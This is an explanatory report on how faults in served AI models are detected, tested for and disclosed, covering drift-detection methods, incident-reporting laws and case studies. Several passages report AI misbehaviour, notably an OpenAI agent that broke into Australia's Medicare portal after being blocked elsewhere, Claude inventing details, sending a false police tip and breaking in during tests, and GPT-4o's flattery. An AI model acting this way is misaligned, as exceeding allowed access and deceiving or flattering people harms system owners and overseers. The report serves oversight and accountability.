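If a surge of complaints means a 13% chance of a fault, as in the example above, an investigation is worthwhile when the loss from missing the fault would be more than about eight times the expense of looking for it. The search may still fail to find the fault, as OpenAI's did with Fitch's.

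Anthropic closed Laurenzo's report on GitHub after Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered it. Some hours later, in the Hacker News discussion, Cherny told another customer that the model had done no reasoning on certain turns and had made up details such as a version number, even though the customer had set effort to high. He said his team was investigating. Another reader asked why the report was still closed, since most customers would never see Cherny's comment.

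### Reading customers' conversations

Cherny found this out by reading five conversations that the customer had submitted. He could then separate the bad turns from the good ones, which is impossible with only an overall complaint rate. He might not have seen the conversations without the customer's permission.

According to Cherny, a submitted report shows Anthropic's staff only that conversation, not the rest of the customer's code. But a coding conversation contains every file the model has read, which can be much of the code, so customers with trade secrets or patients' records have good reason not to send one. The faults these customers encounter are then underrepresented in the reports engineers can study, and if their work is also unusually difficult, those may be the faults most worth studying.

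Developers can learn some things without reading users' conversations. Cherny confirmed the customer's effort setting from usage records, and OpenAI didn't need conversations to compare returning users with hardware. Vanik suggested that Anthropic track how often scripts like his fire across all its users, as an early warning. A customer's computer could count these and send only the total, but a list of phrases detects only bad habits that somebody has already noticed.

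Deleting old records protects customers but also removes evidence of how a model behaved before a suspected decline. Vanik wrote that Claude Code deletes session files after 20 days unless the user changes a setting. He had lost most of his logs from January, when he thought Claude was working well, so his detailed comparison starts on 30 January, only ten days before the first change in the table.

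## How to test whether a served model has changed

Vanik relied on old logs, but a tester can instead record a model's answers to fixed prompts and send the same prompts again later. These tests don't depend on complaints, and some cost only a few dollars a year. But most show only that the answers have changed, not that they have got worse.

### Fixed prompts on a schedule

The simplest test needs only ordinary access to the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends the same prompts every few hours, in rounds of 800 short requests. It converts the answers into lists of numbers, measures how far these are from the first round's, and adds up the evidence over successive rounds.

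The researchers tried the test on a model they ran themselves, with a round every hour. It detected a different model, a new version, new serving software and lower-precision weights in the first round after each change. But when they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0.7 to 0.6, the test took 18 rounds to detect the change. With a round every four hours, that would take three days.

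A tester needs far fewer requests if the prompts are well chosen. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. On such a prompt, the model can output either token even at a temperature of zero, because rounding and server load shift the scores slightly.

Ties are useful because a model's odds of choosing one token over another are e^(difference in scores / temperature). If an update moves the difference by 0.001, the odds change by 0.1% at a temperature of 1, but by a factor of about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.0001. At that lower temperature, almost any change to the weights therefore makes the model choose the same one of the tied tokens nearly every time.

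The researchers record 50 answers to each tied prompt, then check the model later by sending five such prompts three times each. With an exact tie, the three answers to a prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), so a tester who used only one prompt would get frequent false alarms. All five prompts will each get three matching answers only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. The method does not work on every service. In a later search of 131 services, the researchers found tied prompts on 78%. On two of the others, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so they could not see its first token.

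A test that compares a service with its own past also assumes that the service was sound at the start. If a tester had begun on 6 August 2025, the day after Claude's routing bug appeared, the baseline would already have included the fault.

### Comparison with a trusted copy

Comparing the served model with a trusted reference copy removes that weakness. If a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run a reference copy. Only Anthropic can do this for Claude, but customers of a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from Anthropic's own service.

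Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match. For each prompt, they calculate the average agreement between pairs of reference answers (A), pairs of answers from the service (B), and pairs with one of each (C). The test statistic is A + B − 2C, averaged over the prompts.

If the service runs the same model, mixed pairs agree about as often as the others and the statistic is close to zero. Suppose that two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service answers also at 12, and a mixed pair at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain it, the tester shuffles all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. The tester repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the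 tester concludes that the answers differ.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against distortions such as reduced precision and hidden watermarks. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful, and still found that 11 services differed from the published weights. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

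Small losses of precision are harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), about 72 requests using a prompt with many plausible answers were enough to detect that a 4-bit version of a small model was serving a tenth of the traffic. A more predictable prompt did not reveal it.

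### A test worked by hand

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use an even simpler comparison. They ask a model to pick something from a short list, such as a number or a colour, because different models favour different answers. In an invented example, a tester asks a trusted copy and the service for a colour 50 times each and compares the answers.

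| Answer | Trusted copy | Service | Expected in each if nothing changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 28 | 12 | 20 |
| Blue | 16 | 24 | 20 |
| Green | 6 | 14 | 10 |

1. Calculate the expected counts. If nothing has changed, both columns come from the same model, so the best estimate for each colour is the average of the two.
2. For each count, square its distance from the expected count and divide by the expected count. Red gives 8²/20 = 3.2, blue 4²/20 = 0.8 and green 4²/10 = 1.6. These add up to 5.6 for each column, or 11.2 in total. This is Pearson's chi-squared statistic.
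3. Convert the total into a probability. With three possible answers, the chance of a total this large when nothing has changed is e^(−11.2/2), or about 0.37%. (Longer lists need a different formula.)
4. Combine several prompts. Turn each prompt's probability p into tan(π(0.5 − p)), average the results, and convert the average back with 0.5 − arctan(average)/π.

The last step keeps uninformative prompts from masking a revealing one. It converts a probability of 50% to zero and a probability of 0.37% to 86. If the tester used five prompts, and one gave 0.37% while the other four gave 50%, the converted values would average 17.2, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 1.8%. That is below the usual 5% limit, so the tester would conclude that the answers had changed. A plain average of the five probabilities would be 40%, well above the limit.

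Miao and colleagues test for a change by storing 1,000 reference answers to each of five prompts and comparing them with 50 new ones. To evaluate the test, they replaced each of 16 models with each of the others. For the four models on which they reported accuracy by sample size, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. But they replaced the model for every request, so this result doesn't show how well the test detects a change that affects only some requests.

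*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for the harder case in which a different model answers only some requests. The researchers run the genuine weights themselves and calculate how improbable each of the service's answers is under those weights. Because a change of settings makes the whole batch more or less improbable, they first correct for any shift that the answers share. They then count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable.

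When a different model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test had a median power of 99% across 16 combinations. In one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the change. The test would probably also have missed Claude's routing bug in its early weeks, when the bug affected 0.8% of requests. A sample of 200 would have included only 1.6 faulty requests on average, and the test needed at least six improbable answers to raise an alarm.

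### The probabilities of a single token

Some services return each answer with the probabilities the model gave its most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the answer itself. Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 40% to 41%. By the earlier formula, a tester who saw only answers would need about 30,000 from each version to detect the rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. A tester who sees the probabilities can read the change almost directly.

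Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record up to 20 log probabilities. They average each token's log probability over ten replies and compare the averages with those from ten later replies. Their test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages, which they assess with a permutation test, as Gao and colleagues do.

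They tried the token test on models they had deliberately altered by amounts ranging from tiny to drastic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 at separating altered models from originals. Repeating a 100-question algebra test scored 0.878, and Gao and colleagues' method scored 0.670. The token test could detect a single step of further training.

They then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies can tell how many of those suspected changes were real. The method also depends on providers returning probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

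The table compares the costs of these tests. The prices come from different models, so only the large differences mean much.

| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Published cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompts (Leshin and colleagues) | Ordinary access | 800 | None |
| Tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Temperature of zero and a visible first token | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
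| Agreement between answers (Gao and colleagues) | A trusted copy | 200 to 250 | Under $1 a check |
| Picking from a list (Miao and colleagues) | A trusted copy | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 a check |
| Improbable answers (Mei and colleagues) | The model's weights | 200 | Up to $0.16 a check, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | A service that returns probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |

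The last figure looks lower than it should because it assumes one request an hour, and a full check takes ten requests. A full check every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

### Why harmless changes raise alarms

Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a different total. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of a model's calculations can depend on the chip, the serving software and how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

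The choice of serving program can change a model's answers substantially. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on six serving programs with the same chip and settings. One reasoning model scored 78.5% on a maths test with the standard program and 61.9% with Ollama. The final answer differed on 27.4% of the questions, but the score fell by only 16.6 points because the other changes either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

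That case was harmful, but a sensitive test also raises alarms when nothing important has happened. One alarm from Leshin and colleagues' system came after the provider Parasail moved a model to different hardware because a machine had failed. Another provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm in nearly every round in November 2025.

A tester can reduce false alarms by allowing for the variation that honest providers introduce. Mei and colleagues set their alarm threshold using 16 to 19 acceptable configurations. When they left out five common settings that discourage repetition, they wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9% of checks on short answers. Including those settings reduced the rate to 3.5%.

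This tolerance makes real changes harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues adjusted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test to allow for the same configurations, neither detected that a different model was answering a tenth of requests. Mei and colleagues' own test passed services with 4-bit weights when answers were short, though a customer who had paid for full precision might object to that.

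### Whether the answers got worse

None of these tests measures quality. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link (R² = 0.39) between how much two services' answers differed and how much their scores on a programming test differed. Some services gave very different answers that were almost all wrong.

Any of these tests would probably have detected the April 2025 GPT-4o update on its first day, but OpenAI already knew it had changed the model and lacked a test for flattery.

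Quality tests cost more to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) report that the DailyBench project tested five models on a set of benchmarks four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest running the cheap test often and investigating further when it raises an alarm. That investigation could be a paired evaluation like the one described earlier, in which both versions attempt the same tasks.

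The follow-up test has to use the settings that customers use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a model deliberately given harmful training could pass with its reasoning turned on and fail with it turned off. Operators often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so a pass in one mode is weak evidence about the other.

### Continuous evaluation on the live service

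*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calculates the cost of having a second model, called a judge, grade live answers continuously. In Li's design, a cheap judge grades every answer and a better one grades a sample. At Li's prices, the cheap judge costs about $195 per million answers, and grading them all with the better one would cost $1,560.

Li keeps a separate running score for each topic and each quality being graded. In a test with an artificial decline limited to one topic, the separate scores detected the problem, but a single score for all topics never did, even when the better judge graded 30% of the answers.

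The judge that grades a served model's answers is also a model, and its provider may change it. To tell whether the judge or the served model has changed, Li has the judge regrade a fixed set of human-graded answers at regular intervals. If the judge gave these answers an average of 0.72 in January and 0.60 in March, the judge must have changed, because the answers are the same. The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs where Li replaced one version of a Gemini judge with another, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li gave the judge stricter instructions.

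Li also tested the common shortcut of repeating an ordinary 5% significance test each time a new grade arrives, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own method controls false alarms, but it is designed to attribute any change in grades to the judge if the product and the judge change at about the same time. A real decline could therefore go unnoticed until somebody replaces or recalibrates the judge. Li created the quality declines artificially, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a fault like Claude's.

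### Faults that these tests miss

A pass applies only to the prompts, settings and servers that the test happened to cover. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller is honest. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

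Tests can also miss faults at honest providers. Claude's routing was sticky, meaning it tended to keep a session on the same server. With 0.8% of requests affected, a tester who sent 200 requests in one session would have had less than a 1% chance of starting on a faulty server. A tester who opened 200 separate sessions would have had about an 80% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰).

A one-token test checks only the start of an answer. If a provider made its model stop sooner at busy times, the answers might get shorter while the first token looked the same.

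No test run through the API would have detected Claude Code's decline in 2026, because Anthropic had made all three changes in the software around the model. A tester would have had to use Claude Code itself, and even then a fresh session would not have shown the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. To catch it, the tester could have asked Claude to make a design choice and explain it, left the session idle for 61 minutes, continued for several turns, and then asked for the reason behind the choice. The tester would have had to think of including the idle period. Each trial takes more than an hour, although a tester can run many at once.

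## When to admit a fault and when the law requires a report

A developer that has confirmed a fault must then decide when to disclose it. When requests to Claude began failing in June 2026, Anthropic posted a notice within six minutes, but it told customers about Claude Code's deletion bug only 13 days after fixing it. The law limits this delay only for much more serious incidents than these.

### What an early notice gains and risks

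Early notice of a fault lets users protect themselves. A programmer who hears that a coding tool was faulty between two dates can recheck work from that period, even if the company has already repaired the tool. Customers who know that engineers are looking for a fault may also be more willing to send examples of it.

A company that discloses a fault early may get the facts wrong. Anthropic's status notice of 9 September 2025 gave an end date for Claude's routing bug that was two weeks too early, so anyone who relied on it could have trusted faulty answers for up to nine more days. A notice that describes an unfixed security hole can also help attackers.

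A company can weigh the harm of a false notice against the harm of silence. Suppose a false notice would do 3 units of harm, and another week of silence about a real fault would do 12. Publishing is worthwhile if the probability p of a fault satisfies 12p > 3(1 − p), or p > 20%. In the earlier case, a surge of complaints raised the probability to only 13%, while a dated, reproducible example raised it to 82%, so the company should wait for such an example before announcing a fault. A more careful statement, such as "we are investigating reports of worse answers", does less harm if it turns out to be wrong. If that harm is 1 unit and the statement helps users just as much, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the surge alone justifies publishing it.

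When the danger is a security hole, the company can warn the system's owner privately and publish the details after the hole is fixed. OpenAI could have done this in August 2026, after it found that one of its agents had broken into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public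 data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it discovered the breach in mid-August, during a review that followed the July break-in at Hugging Face.

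| Interval | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI did not know | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least |
| The email lay unread | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| The agency checked the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The agency therefore heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for about two thirds of that time, and for the remaining third it knew but had not told the agency. (The more common figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.) If someone at OpenAI had noticed the breach before the team recorded it, the second period would be longer.

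The email was private, so it does not count as acknowledgement. The government revealed the breach on about 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it. OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. The acknowledgement lag was therefore about 47 days, or slightly less if an earlier comment to reporters counts. OpenAI was not responsible for all of the delay, since the released messages show government staff worrying that it would announce the breach before they were ready.

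OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. This was a weak reason to wait in this case, because Services Australia needed to know only which page was vulnerable and roughly how the agent had got in. The flaw was still there when the agency's staff checked in mid-September, so for at least four weeks OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server that others might have found.

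OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. An earlier email might have met the same delays, but they would have started sooner.

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay in disclosure. His government set up a task force to investigate, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and is planning AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI named the four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local task force on AI cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

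*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a parliamentary hearing on 6 October at which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and he promised immediate notice of future breaches and support for mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". At the time of the hearing, Anthropic had known for about a week that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It told the police the day after the hearing.

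### The reporting rules

The first American law with a deadline for AI incidents is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
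- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The risk has to be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
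- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may correct the report later, which addresses the concern that led OpenAI to wait for a full account. California's separate data breach law is more lenient. It sets a 30-day limit but lets companies take longer to determine a breach's scope, according to Orrick's *California strengthens its data breach notification requirements* (2025).

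New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a shorter deadline. Under *Section 1422* (New York State Legislature, 2026), the developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has. The section takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Article 55, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal quotes it. The voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health,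 rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical triage. The European Commission's draft guidance, as summarised by the accounting and consulting network RSM, requires a report even when the causal link is indirect, for example if a system nudged a person towards a harmful decision. The duty has applied since August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, which Cooley reports came into force on 27 July, postponed the main rules for listed high-risk uses, including the rules that define them, to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 probably has little practical effect until then.

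| Rule | Incidents covered | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer discovers the incident | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts supporting a reasonable belief | From 1 January 2027 |
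| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No event specified | In force |
| EU code of practice | The same, with cyberattacks named | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Voluntary |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread rights violations or disrupted infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident | Mostly without effect until December 2027 |

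The Medicare breach almost certainly fell outside California's law. It hurt nobody, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. New York's law, had it been in force, would have excluded the breach for the same reasons. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest, but it probably does not cover an internal test of an unreleased model that reached a server in Australia.

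### Whether a deadline speeds up discovery

Every deadline in the table that names a starting event runs from what the developer knows, so these rules can shorten only the time between learning of a problem and reporting it. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report 26 days earlier than the actual one. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days in which the company did not know about the breach.

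The rules could reward a company for not looking for incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten reportable incidents in a year. One monitors its models closely and reports the nine it finds, while the other finds and reports only two. Both have obeyed the law, but the careful company has more than four times as many incidents to explain to regulators and the press. The Commission has tried to reduce this disincentive by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but newspapers are free to treat it as one.

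OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records in the summer of 2026, evidently without a reporting deadline forcing them to. But OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic's search. This is the best argument for a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident, because one company's report can help another detect its own incidents sooner. The European Commission gives early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73. California gives up much of this benefit by keeping the reports out of public records. Its emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

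Under New York's "reasonable belief" standard, a company that already has the evidence cannot delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. If a reviewer reads an alarming transcript and dismisses it too readily, a regulator could argue that the 72 hours began when the reviewer read it. But the 72 hours cannot begin until the developer has learned the facts, and in most of the 2026 cases nobody had opened the transcript.

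The duties to monitor are vaguer. Large developers in California must publish a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for not following it. New York requires the same in more detail and can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company that promised to review every agent transcript and then read none would break the law even if it had found no incidents. But each company writes its own framework, so it can promise less.

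The EU goes further and will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Signatories of the code agree to check media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents. None of these duties sets a numerical requirement, such as the share of transcripts a company must read or how soon it must read them.

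California also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which would make it hard for them to claim ignorance. New York's act has no comparable section. Whistleblower protections also don't help when nobody at the company has read the transcript that shows the misbehavior.

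Members of the public can report incidents in both states, but the authorities must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Public reporting also depends on the victim noticing the incident. Services Australia apparently did not know that an AI agent had been in its portal until OpenAI told it.

A stricter rule already exists for American health records. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, the deadline for reporting a breach is counted from the day the organisation knew of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had trouble defending the eleven months in which its biological classifiers did not run on contractor platforms, since a single test message would have exposed the gap. The Medicare breach would be harder to judge, because it is unclear how quickly a diligent company should find one bad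 run among billions. Courts would also have to avoid judging in hindsight, when most faults look obvious.

A deadline doesn't guarantee punctual reports either. Between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to an audit described in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

### Ordinary quality regressions

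None of these rules requires a developer to report that its product has got worse. Claude's serving bugs and Claude Code's decline wasted customers' time and money, but they caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing near $1 billion in damage. A model that loses its earlier reasoning because of a bug is not deceiving its developer. GPT-4o's flattery would have to be reported in California or New York only if it had led to one of the listed harms. Under the EU code, serious harm to a user's mental health could be enough.

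The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists "significant drops in accuracy", misclassifications and downtime as examples of an incident or malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton. To be reportable, a drop must still lead, at least indirectly, to one of the serious harms. The report goes to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, so a provider could meet the duty without telling its customers.

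Suppose a hospital uses a triage tool built on a general-purpose model, and a bug like Claude's routing fault makes the tool miss a heart attack. Once the postponed rules apply, the tool's provider would have ten days to report the incident after becoming aware of it if the patient died. Nobody would have to report the same bug if it only spoiled the work of thousands of programmers.

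## Which explanations of fast and slow discovery hold up on other cases

The table ranks the faults described so far by the longest detection lag the evidence allows. It leaves out Claude Code's lower effort setting, which Anthropic chose on purpose, and it cannot include faults nobody has found.

| Incident | Onset | Detection lag | First public admission | Affected share | Who noticed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
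| Claude outage | 16 June 2026 | 0 to 6 minutes | Same day | About 10% of Sonnet and Opus requests | Not published |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | 7 July 2025 (earlier antisemitic replies: 5 July) | 7 to 13 hours (from 5 July: 54 to 84) | 8 July | Not published | Probably users |
| Claude: corrupted text, Opus 4.1 | 25 Aug 2025 | At most 56.5 hours | 29 Aug | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 1 to 3 days | 25 or 27 April | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI's testers, then users |
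| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | At most 4 days | 23 April | Three models in Claude Code | Anthropic's engineers |
| Claude: compiler bug, Haiku 3.5 | 26 Aug 2025 | At most 9 days | 9 Sept | Not published | Not published |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | At most 15 days | 23 April | Sessions idle for over an hour | Customers |
| Claude: routing bug | 5 Aug 2025 | Probably 24 to 30 days | 9 Sept | 0.8%, later up to 16%, of Sonnet 4 requests | Customers |
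| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | At most 54 days | 28 Sept | One run among billions | OpenAI, reviewing old runs |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | 72 days | 9 Oct | One message | Anthropic, in test logs |
| Codex start-up fault | 1 Oct 2025 | About 99 days | 9 Jan 2026, with the fix | Computers set up in certain ways | A customer |
| Claude's break-ins during tests | April 2026 (earliest) | 85 to 114 days (earliest) | 30 July | 6 of 141,006 runs | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
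| Early Opus 4.6's break-in | January 2026 | 6 to 8 months | 9 Sept | Not published | Anthropic, collecting records for METR |
| Safeguards off for contractors | May 2025 | About 11 months | 14 Aug 2026 | All contractor traffic | Anthropic, prompted by something it has not published |

### How Microsoft's incidents came to light

No row lists an automatic monitor as the means of discovery, although one probably caught the outage. The absence makes monitors look worse than they are, because companies seldom publish a long account of a fault that an alarm caught in its first minutes. Chen and colleagues got a fairer picture from Microsoft's internal incident records, using hundreds of thousands from generative-AI services and the same number from other cloud services. They kept only incidents that engineers had already dealt with.

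| | AI services | Other cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

Excluding false alarms raises the share reported by people in AI services only slightly, from 38.3% to about 39.5%. In those services, reports from people were less likely to be false than alarms from monitors, while elsewhere the reverse was true. Staff may have screened out the weakest complaints before opening a record, so the 6.6% false-report rate doesn't apply to raw complaints on a forum.

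The last row suggests why people found so many of the faults. Microsoft's alarms for AI services were far less varied, and many were adapted from other kinds of service. Chen and colleagues add that users often report invalid output, so people probably found more than 38.3% of faults like Claude's serving bugs. The study counts engineers and customers together, and it does not measure how long each fault lasted before anyone reported it.

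It does show that 14.3% of the AI incidents reported by people had to move from one team to another, compared with 9.3% of those detected by monitors. The incidents people reported also took longer to resolve. A monitor's alarm identifies the failing service and often links to instructions for fixing it, which a customer's complaint can rarely do.

### Seven explanations and six more cases

Several things might make one fault come to light sooner than another:

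- whether people other than the user can see the output
- how much harm the fault does
- what share of requests it affects
- whether it began with a release that people knew about
- how easily an engineer can reproduce it
- whether anyone had the job of looking for it
- whether the developer had an interest in believing the reports

The incidents in the first table are a poor test of these explanations, because most of the explanations came from those incidents. The conditions also tend to occur together. Grok's antisemitic posts were public, shocking and easy to find, so any of the three could have been why xAI reacted within a day. Six other cases help to distinguish between the explanations.

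Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft deleted some of them and suspended the account within 16 hours of its release, after Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people in early February 2024. On 21 February, pictures of Black Nazi soldiers spread on social media, and Google admitted the problem the same day, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). It paused pictures of people the next morning (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). About three weeks after the launch, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests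 where a range made no sense.

According to xAI's account in Gizmodo, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. This went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI published its explanation on the night of 15 May, less than 43 hours after the change.

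OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with an automatic switch to decide which questions needed a slower, more thorough model. Sam Altman wrote on 8 August that the switch had failed for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, when it found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since GPT-5.1's launch. The increase did not look especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious.

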